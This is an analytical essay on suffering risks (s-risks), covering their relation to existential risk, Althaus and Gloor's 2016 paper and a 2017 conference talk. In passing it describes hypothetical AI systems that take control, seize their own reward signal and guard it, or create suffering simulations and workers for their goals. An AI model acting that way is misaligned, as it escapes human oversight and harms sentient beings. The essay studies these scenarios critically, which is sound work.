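The revision also did not make the name any clearer about scale. One reader complained that, unlike "existential", it does not indicate the stakes, and could not find a term for a risk of serious but less than astronomical suffering, such as the factory farming of aliens. "Catastrophic suffering risk" was a candidate, but it sounds worse than a plain suffering risk. Someone who had done research on s-risks replied that they had no perfectly clear definition either, and that they used the term when suffering was astronomical and bad enough to make the value of the whole future negative. That standard is stricter than any the institute published, and it would rule out the 10<sup>25</sup> example.

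### Are s-risks a kind of existential risk?

Althaus and Gloor wrote that people "should differentiate" between suffering risks and existential risks, which they described as risks of "mere" extinction or failed potential. They were proposing to use "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom did. They had just complained that his definition lumps vast suffering together with extinction, a complaint that makes sense only if his definition already covers vast suffering. They still left room for s-risks that are also existential, writing that a future with vast happiness and vast suffering is an s-risk "but not necessarily a (severe) x-risk". In an early comment on the EA Forum, Baumann took a similar position, describing FRI's work on astronomical suffering as "related to, but not the same, as x-risk reduction".

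According to the transcript of his talk nine months after the paper, Daniel said that his definition of s-risks "makes them a subclass of existential risk", though one distinct from extinction risks. The definition alone doesn't establish this, because it concerns how much suffering an outcome contains, while Bostrom's concerns lost potential. The conclusion also requires a premise about what else the outcome contains. Daniel didn't state that premise, but his examples implied it. He asked the audience to picture a large population of digital minds in endless solitary confinement across the universe, or factory farming on a galactic scale, and neither outcome contains much happiness.

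The written notes contain an exception to the claim that s-risks are a subclass of existential risks, in a passage that Daniel or his colleagues revised in June 2019. Daniel describes a universe in which a quarter is full of suffering and three quarters are full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might regard that universe as humanity's full potential, in which case the outcome would be an s-risk but not an existential risk. The transcript has no such passage, so the Boston audience heard the claim without the exception.

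Sotala and Gloor's answer, published between the talk and that revision, is the most precise of the three. They argued that futures of negative value are "the worst category of existential risks". They also applied "s-risk" to outcomes "of a lesser severity", which some value systems would not rank as worse than extinction but nearly everybody would still want to avoid. The worst s-risks are therefore a kind of existential risk under their definition, while the status of the others is left open.

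The LessWrong wiki instead treated s-risks as a kind of existential risk. In an earlier revision, ignoranceprior and colleagues wrote that s-risks "can be considered a form of" existential risk, and an editor later strengthened this to "are an example of" it. The page now has a table that sorts existential risks by whether they involve extinction and whether they involve vast suffering. An artificial intelligence with the wrong goals might wipe out humanity, or wipe out humanity and also simulate many suffering alien civilisations. It might spare humanity and fill the universe with severe suffering, or keep people as pets, with little room to grow but no immense suffering. The table clearly separates extinction from s-risk, but it has no place for an s-risk that isn't existential, the case that bothered Althaus, Gloor and eventually Daniel.

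In *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, MichaelA (2020) set out to correct two mistakes that writers had often made by then: treating one of these terms as a synonym for another, and presenting one concept as lying wholly inside another. His diagrams show the concepts as overlapping circles.

### What "potential" means

How far s-risks and existential risks overlap depends on what "potential" means in Bostrom's definition, where an existential risk that isn't extinction has to "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. Bostrom can't have meant capability alone, because both his 2002 categories and his 2013 definition refer to what is desirable. If potential meant only how far a civilisation can spread, how many minds it can support and how much it can find out, a technologically mature civilisation that depended on vast numbers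 of suffering computer programs would have lost none of it. Its suffering would then be an s-risk but not an existential risk, as would a universe that a thriving civilisation had deliberately turned into a torture chamber.

If potential means potential for good, the answer depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. Let *H* be the amount of happiness in a future, *S* the amount of suffering, and *r* a person's normative exchange rate, the units of happiness they require to make up for one unit of suffering. The future is worth *H* − *rS*, so it has positive value only if *r* is less than *H*/*S*.

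In Daniel's universe, *H*/*S* is three. For someone with an exchange rate of one, the universe is worth half as much as one filled entirely with happiness, and for someone with a rate of two, a quarter as much. For someone with a rate of four, it is worse than an empty universe, and bringing it about would be at least as great a loss as extinction. People with different values will therefore disagree about whether the same outcome curtails humanity's potential, and about whether the loss is drastic. The threshold is much higher in Althaus and Gloor's example, where happiness outweighs the suffering for anyone with an exchange rate below ten billion.

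The question has a clear answer in two special cases. If a person thinks that only a future free of severe suffering would fulfil humanity's potential, then every s-risk is an existential risk by definition. If a person thinks that even the best achievable future contains vast suffering, perhaps because a very large civilisation can't prevent all of it, then some s-risks are part of fulfilling that potential and are not existential risks. Daniel's exception is an example of the second case.

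Later definitions of existential catastrophe draw the boundary differently. The EA Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe* uses a stricter definition, an event that "destroys humanity's longterm potential". By that test, a universe that is three quarters happy would count as a catastrophe only on strongly suffering-focused views. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves considers whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value. The choice matters a great deal for s-risks. An event might raise the chance of a hellish future from one per cent to fifty per cent but leave the best possible future within reach. If potential means the best that could still happen, the event has destroyed none of it. In terms of expected value, the event could be worse than extinction, because extinction reduces the value of the future to about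 zero and a likely hell takes it below zero.

The managers of the foundation's fund disagreed about the 10<sup>25</sup> example in this way. The reader who had called that future amazing asked whether the fund considered human extinction less bad. One manager replied that this was not the fund's position and would not affect its grants. That manager personally held the view, but Jonas Vollmer, who ran the fund with them, thought the future with 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings "vastly better" than extinction. By Bostrom's 2013 definition, the first manager has good reason to call the creation of those beings an existential catastrophe, but Vollmer does not.

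## Why did the 2016 paper call s-risks a neglected priority?

Althaus and Gloor wrote their 2016 paper for people who wanted to improve the far future and mostly tried to do so by preventing human extinction. They thought discussions of the future too often considered only two outcomes, extinction and utopia. Humanity could also survive and have a terrible future, and few people were working to prevent that.

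In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) later listed three premises that someone must accept to prioritise s-risks: that we should try to improve the long-term future, that avoiding severe suffering comes before goals such as a flourishing civilisation, and that the most effective way to reduce suffering is to prevent particularly bad outcomes. Althaus and Gloor took concern for the long-term future for granted and left most of the moral case to a companion essay. Their paper is mainly about how much suffering to expect and whether anyone can do something about it.

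### Lottery tickets

Althaus and Gloor compared reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. A tiny portion of the tickets lead to utopias that almost everyone would welcome. Other good tickets lead to futures with vast happiness and perhaps some serious suffering, much like Omelas, the city in Ursula K. Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The bad tickets lead to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preventing extinction buys more tickets but doesn't make them any better.

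Two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether saving humanity is good, because they may have different normative exchange rates. A person's exchange rate is the number of units of happiness they think it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering. Suppose both people expect 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. (Althaus and Gloor gave no such figures, so these are only an illustration.) At an exchange rate of 10, the suffering cancels 10 units of happiness and the future is worth 90. At a rate of 1,000, the future is worth −900.

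The alternative to buying tickets is improving them. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and extinction counts as zero, the two strategies compare as follows:

| Exchange rate | Value of the future if humanity survives | Gain from raising survival to 81 per cent | Gain from cutting expected suffering by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | −900 | −9 | 80 |

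Someone with an exchange rate of 10 thinks the future is very good, yet gains almost as much from improving it as from making it more likely. That person can't decide what to do from the table alone, because nobody knows whether raising the chance of survival by a percentage point is harder than cutting suffering by a tenth.

Althaus and Gloor wrote that preventing extinction is good by a person's values only if their "expected ratio" of happiness to suffering exceeds their exchange rate. This test works only if one averages happiness and suffering separately across possible futures and then divides. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, the other with 100 of each. Expected happiness is 550 and expected suffering is 50.5, a ratio of about 11. For someone with an exchange rate of 100, the gamble is therefore bad, with a value of −4,500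 (550 − 100 × 50.5). Averaging the two futures' ratios, 1,000 and 1, would give about 500 and make the gamble wrongly appear good.

The lottery picture is also a simplification, because many projects affect both the number of tickets and their quality, as Althaus and Gloor acknowledged in a footnote. Work on global stability probably makes humanity more likely to survive, and to do well if it survives. Disaster shelters might help people survive but lead to a worse future, if the societies that rebuilt had worse values or more dangerous arms races than ours. The cause of extinction also matters. An asteroid that killed everyone would end human history, but an AI system that killed everyone might go on to settle other galaxies and create suffering there. Preventing that kind of extinction would therefore replace one ticket with another rather than add one.

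### Where a high exchange rate comes from

An exchange rate of 1,000 may look eccentric. FRI had defended the moral outlook behind such rates less than three weeks earlier, in an essay that is now online as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). An online bibliography lists it as Gloor (2016), *The case for suffering-focused ethics*, with the date 26 August, while Sotala and Gloor cite it as the work of Gloor and Mannino. It added four separate intuitions, any one of which could lead somebody to put suffering first:

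- *Making people happy matters more than making happy people.* A traveller can fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to another planet and help a thousand miserable ones. Many people would help the thousand.
- *Happiness can't make up for torture.* The reader chooses between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of perfect bliss in a machine. Someone who refuses the bliss doesn't think that happiness can outweigh suffering of that kind, at least in their own life.
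- *Happiness is the absence of suffering.* A thousand monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that is about to collapse. A button would fill their last ten minutes with euphoria. Pressing it seems nice but hardly urgent, whereas turning mild pain into agony for a thousand people would obviously matter.
- *Other values have diminishing returns.* Ten billion people live in perfect happiness. Most people would not want a population a billion times larger if everyone in it then had a worse life with some strong suffering, even if all the lives were still worth living.

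These intuitions don't all produce an exchange rate in the ordinary sense. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for torture has no finite rate for torture, so even a very high ratio of happiness to suffering won't persuade them. Diminishing returns to happiness make the rate depend on the size of the future. If happiness is worth only its square root while suffering counts in full, a future with 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is worth 10 − 1 = 9. A future ten thousand times larger with the same proportions is worth 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000. For someone who values happiness this way, space settlement could turn a good future into a bad one without making anybody's life worse.

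Each thought experiment has a weakness, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay concedes several. Most people may be indifferent about the monks only because the monks are already meditating. Taking euphoria away from monks who already had it might seem bad. Somebody who treats new happy lives as neutral has trouble explaining why it is better to have a very happy child than a fairly happy one. If nothing can compensate for suffering above some threshold, it is unclear why a pain just below it should be so different. The choice about torture and bliss concerns one person's own life, and people have many reasons for taking or refusing such a bargain, including a taste for adventure.

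The essay gives a further example to separate those reasons from the experiences themselves. Someone at the beach will happily cross hot sand for a swim. Suppose instead that a computer could produce the experiences separately, using a tenth of its power for moments of burning feet and the rest for moments of swimming, with no memory connecting them. It is much less obvious that one should run this program. This is a good reason not to infer an exchange rate for strangers directly from the trade-offs people make for themselves, though it doesn't show what the rate for strangers should be.

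### Why people might underestimate future suffering

The comparison also depends on how much happiness and suffering the future is expected to contain. Althaus and Gloor agreed that it probably contains more happiness than suffering, and "plausibly quite a bit" more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they noted that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with enormous amounts of it, so the median future is less likely to be positive than the average suggests. They then gave four reasons for thinking that people expect too little suffering: psychological bias, ignorance of where suffering might come from, the many ways things could go wrong, and misplaced confidence in models of the future.

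The paper's psychological argument begins with people's tendency to look away from horrors. The paper cites research on optimism bias, the habit of overestimating the chance of good events, and mentions wishful thinking. It argues that working to prevent dystopias is depressing compared with the inspiring work of building a utopia. Preventing extinction also appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families, whereas the victims of an s-risk may be distant, strange and small minds that evoke little empathy.

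All of this is a better explanation of why few people work on s-risks than it is evidence that forecasts of the future are wrong. Althaus and Gloor cited research on how people imagine events in their own lives, which may reveal little about how they forecast the fate of civilisations. Bias could also make people too pessimistic. Sotala and Gloor cited a review by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues that found that bad events affect the mind more strongly than good ones. If so, people who spend their working lives thinking about torture may well overestimate how common it will be. Althaus and Gloor themselves said it would be unfair to attribute all optimism about the future to bias.

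### Where the suffering would come from

Althaus and Gloor thought that people also overlooked the possible sources of s-risks. Most discussions of AI safety assumed that the outcome would be either utopia or extinction. But like Tomasik, they thought that an AI system indifferent to suffering might create robot workers or simulated minds that suffer, and would do so for "even the slightest benefit" to its goals. Almost any ambitious goal would also give it a reason to settle space to gain resources. If even a small share of those resources went into activities that involve suffering, the total suffering would be enormous.

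The 2016 paper also described suffering inflicted on purpose. If one side in a conflict is compassionate and the other isn't, the ruthless side can threaten to cause suffering to get its way. Compassion makes the threat effective, so a world where more people care about suffering isn't automatically safer from this danger.

Sotala and Gloor developed these brief sketches a year later in their journal article. They added many more scenarios and sorted them by whether a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, would prevent the suffering or cause it. Without such a system, competition might favour minds that suffer. They took an example from Bostrom, who imagined an economy of digital workers copied from human brains, in which anxious workers might be more productive than happy ones. People might also use better technology for cruelty. In ordinary computer games a player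 kills thousands of computer-controlled opponents, and if future opponents were conscious, one popular game could contain far more victims than players.

A superintelligence might cause suffering in three main ways. It might build worker programs that feel pain, since evolution's use of pain suggests that pain is an efficient way to guide behaviour. It might run simulations of people or of evolution that are detailed enough to be conscious, then delete them once it has the information it needs. Or its designers might give it values that are mostly right but contain one disastrous flaw. As an example of how such a flaw could arise, Sotala and Gloor cited doctors in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. A system that learned its values from such a society might rank modesty above relieving pain.

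Even a system that cared about happiness could be dangerous. Sotala and Gloor cited Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. A system that added up happiness and suffering might therefore use robots that suffer if designing painless ones would take longer.

One objection came from West, who argued on the EA Forum in 2017 that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, so if growing meat from cells becomes cheaper, the same desire for efficiency will end the suffering, just as machines have reduced the demand for slaves. This is a serious reason for hope, but it depends on painless methods also being the cheapest, and West acknowledged that efficiency could lead to games full of conscious characters.

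The researcher Carl Shulman made a more general argument. A rich civilisation could turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure, or the most suffering, per unit of energy. If pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce, and people are even slightly more inclined to create pleasure, then happiness will make up most of the total. Sotala and Gloor replied that this makes suffering unlikely to outweigh happiness, unless a single uncaring power prevents anyone from creating the happiness. But it doesn't make vast suffering unlikely, because someone could use the same technology to create intense suffering as a threat. Shulman's argument is much less reassuring to people who think it takes a great deal of happiness to outweigh a little suffering than to people who weigh the two about equally.

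### Accidental happiness

An indifferent AI system could also create happy minds by accident. If its worker programs can suffer, perhaps they can also enjoy their work, and their happiness might cancel out the suffering. Althaus and Gloor acknowledged this problem, but only in a footnote, which noted that there could be "happy subroutines" as well as suffering ones.

"Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering" replied that anyone who gives even some priority to preventing suffering will probably still find that the risks outweigh the benefits. It also argued that the things people value highly are complex and easy to get wrong, so an indifferent process is more likely to produce strong suffering than anything we would value. It gave the example of a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance from random matter and quickly disappears. Many people wouldn't care much if such a brain were intensely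 happy for a few seconds, because the happiness would have no connection to a life or to anyone's plans, but they would care if it were in agony.

Neither reply would persuade someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. The Boltzmann brain example shows only that many people give isolated happiness less weight than isolated pain, which is the judgement in dispute. It gives no reason to think that accidental pain will be more common than accidental pleasure. If pleasure itself is what matters, as some utilitarians think, it isn't obviously more complicated than pain.

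Sotala and Gloor had a better reply, because it concerns what an AI system would find useful. They cited the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative and positive emotions serve different functions. Fear and anger prompt specific responses to a threat, while joy encourages people to play and explore, which builds skills and friendships over time. A superintelligence that met all its workers' needs might have little use for workers who built up resources of their own, so it might give them negative emotions and hardly any positive ones. This is speculative, since it assumes that artificial minds would have emotions for the same reasons animals do, but it at least explains why the accidents might not cancel out.

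### Many unlikely scenarios

Every scenario in this literature is speculative, and someone could reasonably dismiss each of them. Althaus and Gloor answered that their claim was disjunctive, meaning it would be true if any one of many things happened. For example, if ten independent scenarios each have a 2 per cent chance, the chance that none happens is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent.

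People tend to get such problems wrong. Althaus and Gloor cited experiments by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter, who found that people sometimes judge a broad category less likely than one of its own parts, although it can't be. They also quoted a textbook explanation that people start from the low probability of a single event and don't adjust it upwards enough.

The 18 per cent figure assumes that the scenarios are independent, but several s-risk scenarios require the same things to be true. Suppose all ten require computer programs to be capable of suffering, that there is a 10 per cent chance they are, and that each scenario would then have an independent 20 per cent chance. Each still has a 2 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one happening falls to about 9 per cent. If the scenarios always happened together, that chance would be 2 per cent.

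If the suffering from different scenarios simply adds up, the expected total is the same whether or not the scenarios are independent. Dependence makes vast suffering less likely but worse when it happens.

The same reasoning would work for happiness, since an optimist could list ten unlikely ways in which the future might turn out wonderfully. Each scenario also requires several things to happen. For robot workers to suffer on an astronomical scale, an indifferent AI system might have to take control, spread through space, use workers capable of suffering, and find their suffering useful. If each step has a 40 per cent chance given the steps before it, the chance of all four is 2.6 per cent. Most people overestimate the probability of such chains because detailed stories sound plausible. Althaus and Gloor warned readers about underestimating the chance that at least one of many scenarios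 happens, but not about this opposite mistake.

"Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering: A Neglected Priority" also offers some weak evidence from history. Natural selection, an indifferent process, produced a great deal of misery among wild animals. It also produced whatever happiness they have, so the example is more persuasive to people who think most wild animals have bad lives.

### A million to one

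In a footnote, Althaus and Gloor reported that unnamed "notable effective altruists" had privately told them to expect a million times as much happiness as suffering in the future. Althaus and Gloor thought this ratio far too high. They argued that such an extreme forecast would require enormous evidence, and that taking unknown dangers and faulty models seriously should lead to a more balanced estimate.

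A calculation supports the paper's argument, at least in part. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the future will contain a million units of happiness and one of suffering, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a future with the amounts reversed. Expected happiness is then about 990,000 units and expected suffering about 10,000, a ratio of roughly 99 to 1. Without the 1 per cent doubt, the ratio would be a million to 1, about ten thousand times higher.

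The result depends heavily on how much suffering the bad future contains. If it contains only 1,000 units, perhaps because nobody tries to maximise suffering as people might try to maximise happiness, the same doubt leaves a ratio of about 90,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor wrote that uncertainty should move an estimate towards a symmetrical starting point, but they didn't show that it is symmetrical. Most people want happiness and don't want suffering, which is a reason to start from a ratio that favours happiness.

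The reduction matters most to people with intermediate exchange rates. For someone with an exchange rate of 1, the future is good at either a million to one or 99 to 1. Neither figure matters to someone who thinks nothing can outweigh torture. But a person with an exchange rate of 1,000 would support extinction-risk work on the optimists' estimate and oppose it on the lower one. Nobody has published the reasoning behind the million-to-one estimate, so it is impossible to tell whether the optimists had already allowed for the doubts that Althaus and Gloor raised.

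### Avoiding the worst and reaching the best

Althaus and Gloor conceded that if people who care about both happiness and suffering end up controlling the future, they can probably create more happiness than the suffering others could prevent. This difference in scale would favour working towards utopia, even for somebody who gives suffering somewhat more weight. But they argued that tractability and neglectedness might favour preventing suffering instead.

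On tractability, Althaus and Gloor compared creating a future with vast happiness and little suffering to hitting a bull's-eye among all possible outcomes. They wrote that avoiding the very bad outcomes "could arguably be easier". They applied this to AI by recommending research on the worst ways a system could fail.

Most of the detail behind that recommendation comes from Gloor's June 2016 report on AI safety. According to Gloor, an AI utopia required the right people to build the first superintelligence, and they would have to know how to give it values, have a good description of those values, and avoid many subtle design errors. If each of these four conditions had an independent 50 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be about 6 per cent. Gloor wanted "fail-safe" measures that would limit the suffering if any of this went wrong. Designers could add a simple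 backup goal that would take over if the main goal failed certain tests. Researchers could also test early systems on dummy goals, chosen so that the result would be tolerable if a system unexpectedly became very powerful.

Gloor also asked which failures would be worst. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to use nearly all its resources to make them. A system whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip has almost all its resources left over for defence, research and simulations, any of which might involve suffering. Gloor concluded that the modest goal could be more dangerous. He suspected that systems trained by reward might behave like the paperclip protector, because they could seize control of their own reward signal and then use everything else to guard it. He therefore thought safety work on such systems was especially valuable, though he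 noted that paperclip protectors might also be easier to bargain with.

The bull's-eye comparison is weaker than it first appears. A dart thrown at random will usually miss the bull's-eye, but it will also usually miss any small patch near the edge of the board. If the worst futures are as rare as the best ones, avoiding them is easy mainly because it would probably happen anyway, which leaves little for the work to achieve. Suppose a hellish future has a 2 per cent chance and a utopia a 5 per cent chance. Halving the risk of hell lowers it by one percentage point, while raising the chance of utopia to 8 per cent adds three. The value of the work depends on how much difference it makes, which can't be inferred from the size of the target.

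This claim is also in tension with the earlier ones. Althaus and Gloor argued that vast suffering is more likely than people think, partly because it could come from sources that nobody has yet imagined. Nobody can design safeguards against unknown sources, so the more their case depends on unknown dangers, the less tractable the problem becomes.

Some safety work could make things worse. Gloor worried about "near misses", in which designers almost succeed in giving an AI system human values. A system that wants to fill the universe with human-like beings but is mistaken about what is good for them might cause more suffering than one that ignores sentient beings altogether. He therefore wanted researchers to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first, and warned them not to speed up AI development while doing so. Sotala and Gloor saw a similar risk in giving a system the backup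 goal of reducing suffering, because rival systems could threaten to create suffering in order to control it.

### How neglected was the problem?

Althaus and Gloor wrote that FRI was the only organisation that had made s-risks its main focus. They inferred that some useful work should be easy to find, since nobody had yet done it, and that extra research would be especially valuable.

In a footnote, Althaus and Gloor qualified the claim that s-risks were neglected. They acknowledged that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had put significant effort into reducing s-risks, and said they were particularly indebted to Shulman and Bostrom for identifying them. They maintained that this was still a very small portion of all the work on the long-term future. But if ordinary AI safety research also prevents s-risks, counting only specialised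 organisations understates the attention the problem receives. Sotala and Gloor's first recommendation for reducing s-risks was general work on aligning AI systems with human values.

A problem can also be neglected because there is little that anyone can do about it. But Althaus and Gloor blamed the neglect of s-risks on people's reluctance to think about suffering and their ignorance of its sources, not on an informed judgement that the work was hopeless. Their explanation is plausible for 2016, when even people who worked on extinction risks rarely discussed s-risks. The claim to be the only such organisation is now out of date. DiGiovanni's guide directs readers who want a career in the field to two organisations, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering.

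### Moral uncertainty and cooperation

Althaus and Gloor ended by addressing readers who weren't sure that suffering should come first. They suggested a "moral parliament", in which each moral view gets votes according to how plausible one finds it. Since preventing suffering matters on many moral views, they argued, reducing s-risks should get many votes and significant resources.

Without a parliament, a small doubt can determine the whole decision. Suppose someone expects 100 units of happiness per unit of suffering and is 90 per cent confident that one unit of happiness offsets one unit of suffering, but gives a 10 per cent chance that it takes 1,000. The average value of the future is then 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × (−900), or −0.9, so a person who is nearly sure that the future is good should conclude that it is very slightly bad. This result depends on the arbitrary choice to give a unit of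 happiness the same value under both views. If a unit of suffering has the same value instead, the future is worth −0.9 under the pessimistic view and the average is about 89. A parliament would keep such a choice of units from deciding everything, but it would also give votes to people who want a large future, so it supports dividing resources between the two causes more than it supports putting s-risks first.

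Althaus and Gloor accepted much of this. They wrote that people who care strongly about suffering should welcome some efforts to preserve humanity's options, partly because their own moral views might be wrong. They also wrote that these people should compromise with those who want humanity to spread through space, since other views "often also have their legitimacy". In their view, the two groups could do more by opposing indifference together than by fighting each other.

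They didn't work out such a compromise, but the earlier figures show how one could succeed. Suppose the two groups agree to raise humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent and to cut expected suffering by a tenth. Someone with an exchange rate of 1 gains about 1.1, slightly more than from the extra survival alone. Someone with a rate of 1,000 dislikes the extra survival but gains about 72 overall, and would benefit unless the agreement cut suffering by about 1 per cent or less.

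## What did the 2017 talk mean by "the worst existential risks"?

In a fifty-minute slot in June 2017, Daniel explained s-risks to an audience he assumed was new to them. He called them the worst existential risks because of their place on Bostrom's grid of scope and severity. He then explained why being the worst in that sense doesn't make them the most important thing to work on.

### The occasion

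In March 2017, Labenz (2017) announced in *Save the Date for EA Global Boston and San Francisco* that the Boston event in EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference series, would take place on 2–4 June at Harvard University's Science Center. It was one of the year's two smaller conferences. Its theme was "Frontiers of Effective Altruism", and speakers would explore how to think about speculative topics. Suggested topics ranged from immigration law to lab-grown meat, so a talk about suffering across the universe fit in reasonably well.

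The exact day of the talk is uncertain. Timelines cites a conference schedule that lists it at 11:00 but gives no day. A French translation of the transcript, Daniel (2017), *Pourquoi les risques S sont les pires risques existentiels*, has the date 2 June, the first day of the conference. But the translation describes the transcript's page on the EA Forum as a cross-post of the YouTube video, which didn't go up until 18 June. Someone probably backdated the page to the start of the conference, so the talk could have been on any of the three days.

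### Greta and Matt

Daniel began with a story from *Black Mirror*, a British science fiction series. A man called Matt sells digital copies of human minds as household assistants. One copy, Greta, refuses to serve. To break her will, Matt speeds up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

Daniel didn't mention that, according to a review of the episode by Reactor, Greta has to serve the woman she was copied from, down to getting the floor temperature right and slightly undercooking the toast. The review also says that Matt skips ahead by as much as six months, while he waits only about a minute. At that speed, time inside the device passes roughly 260,000 times faster than outside, and one device running for a year could contain 260,000 years of solitary confinement. Daniel didn't do this calculation, but it helps explain why people who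 worry about s-risks are so concerned with computers, since a single machine could hold more experience than many human lifetimes.

In his written notes, Daniel concluded from the story that artificial minds capable of suffering matter a great deal, and that someone can cause severe suffering without evil intent. Matt makes Greta suffer only to get her to make the toast. Daniel added that the story isn't an s-risk and was virtually certain not to happen. But he claimed that many plausible futures resemble it in the ways that matter, which is close to Althaus and Gloor's argument that many unlikely scenarios can add up to a serious risk.

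### The top right corner of the grid

Daniel then showed Bostrom's diagram and placed examples on it. A fatal car crash is very severe but has only personal scope. Torture for the rest of one's life is arguably even more severe. His real-life example was hens in battery cages, whose lives he considered so bad that it would be better not to bring them into existence. He assumed the audience agreed, citing the mostly vegan food at the conference as a sign, though people avoid animal products for other reasons too.

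Next he enlarged the top right corner of the diagram, which contains existential risks, and put s-risks at the "cosmic" and "hellish" ends that Bostrom had declined to explore. Their scope is cosmic because they could affect beings across a significant part of the universe. He didn't use the word "hellish" on stage, but explained the severity by comparing s-risks with extinction, which removes everything valuable. An s-risk also adds a great deal that people want to avoid.

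Daniel told the audience that he called s-risks the worst because he had "just defined them" to have the worst possible severity and scope. But the definition he gave sets only a minimum amount of suffering. An outcome just above that minimum would count as an s-risk and still be far from the worst possible outcome, particularly if the same future also contained vast happiness. His title fits the s-risks in the extreme corner of the grid better than it fits s-risks in general.

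Scope also means something different for extinction than for s-risks. Extinction affects future generations by preventing them from existing, while an s-risk affects beings by creating them and making them suffer. Someone who thinks that a being who never exists misses nothing would count only the people alive when extinction happens as its victims, which reduces its scope from pan-generational to global. The gap between extinction and s-risks is then larger than the diagram suggests, though it may be much smaller for someone who thinks the main tragedy of extinction is the loss of trillions of happy lives.

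### An argument Daniel rejected

A listener could easily have gone from the title to a conclusion about what to do. Daniel set out that reasoning himself in order to reject it:

1. The best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks.
2. S-risks are the worst risks.
3. Therefore, the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks.

Daniel said in his notes that he wasn't claiming anybody had argued this way, but a reader of the notes on LessWrong still suspected that they contained an argument by definition.

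The fault is in the first premise, which can mean two things. It could be a moral principle that people have a special reason to prevent the worst outcomes, whatever else they expect to happen. In the talk, Daniel mentioned prioritarianism, the view that helping the worst off matters more than helping others, and a "maximum principle", probably meaning maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thought such principles would give people extra reasons to work on s-risks, but he didn't want to rely on them.

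The premise could also be read as a claim about how to have the most impact, and Daniel thought that claim was false on nearly any values. The grid shows only how bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is, how easily anyone can prevent it, or how many people are already trying. If s-risks had a probability of zero, or if nobody could do anything about them, working on them would be pointless however bad they were.

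Whether work on s-risks does more good than work on extinction depends on how likely each is, as well as how bad. Suppose an s-risk would be 100 times as bad as extinction, and a year of work would reduce the probability of either by the same proportion. If the s-risk is 10 times less likely than extinction, the year does 10 times more good when spent on the s-risk. If it is 1,000 times less likely, the year does 10 times more good when spent on extinction, even though s-risks are "the worst" in both cases. The figure of 100 is also disputable, since it depends on how a person weighs happiness against suffering.

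Because Daniel rejected the shortcut, he had to argue separately for the probability, tractability and neglectedness of s-risks. He said at the outset that he couldn't settle whether reducing them was the best use of anyone's time or money.

### Two technologies

Daniel's main claim about probability was that s-risks are "at least not much more unlikely" than extinction from superintelligent AI. He chose that comparison because part of his audience already took AI extinction seriously. He gave no figure for either risk.

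Daniel started with the objection that it is absurd to worry about suffering on a cosmic scale when humans haven't even reached Mars. He said he had reacted in much the same way when he first came across these ideas. He replied that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to underestimate the likelihood of events that have never happened. This is a good reason to distrust a quick dismissal, but it isn't evidence that s-risks are likely. The same tendency can also make people overestimate a risk after hearing a vivid story, like the one Daniel had just told his audience.

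Daniel cited two technologies as positive evidence. One was artificial sentience, the capacity of a computer program or other non-biological system to have experiences, which he said few current views in the philosophy of mind rule out in principle. The other was whole brain emulation, which would mean understanding a human brain in enough detail to build a computer simulation that works the same way. Researchers had drawn up a roadmap for it, with milestones and remaining uncertainties.

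Daniel made the claim about philosophers without naming any of them or describing their arguments. The roadmap is better evidence, but it addresses only whether a computer could do what a brain does. His argument also depended on whether the resulting mind would feel anything, a question he took up only when an audience member asked.

The other technology was superintelligent AI. Daniel deliberately argued very little about it, and nothing he said would have persuaded someone who doubted it was coming. He recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and added that such a system could make possible the other technologies an s-risk would need, above all the ability to settle space. He said Bostrom had already discussed how the two technologies might combine, under the name "mind crime", meaning the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer.

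### Accident, conflict and evil intent

Daniel argued that an s-risk could come about by accident or through conflict, without anyone valuing suffering for its own sake. He was responding to the objection that vast suffering, even with the technology to cause it, seems such a specific outcome that it might require somebody who wants it. He agreed that it was very unlikely anyone would want it.

Daniel gave two examples of accidents. In one, the first artificial minds resemble animals more than people, so they can suffer but can't tell anyone, and their makers might create many of them without noticing anything wrong. In the other, a paperclip maximiser might create the kinds of suffering simulations and workers that Althaus and Gloor had already described. In the notes, Daniel added that the maximiser might run simulations to work out how likely it was to meet aliens who would interfere with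 production, and he compared the workers' pain to the pain that teaches people not to touch a hot plate.

The example of the voiceless minds is the stronger of the two because it requires only that people fail to check whether the minds can suffer, not a superintelligence with strange goals. It also has a precedent, since people have long disagreed about which animals can feel pain. The paperclip example requires suffering to be useful to the system, which Daniel suggested by analogy with evolution but didn't try to prove.

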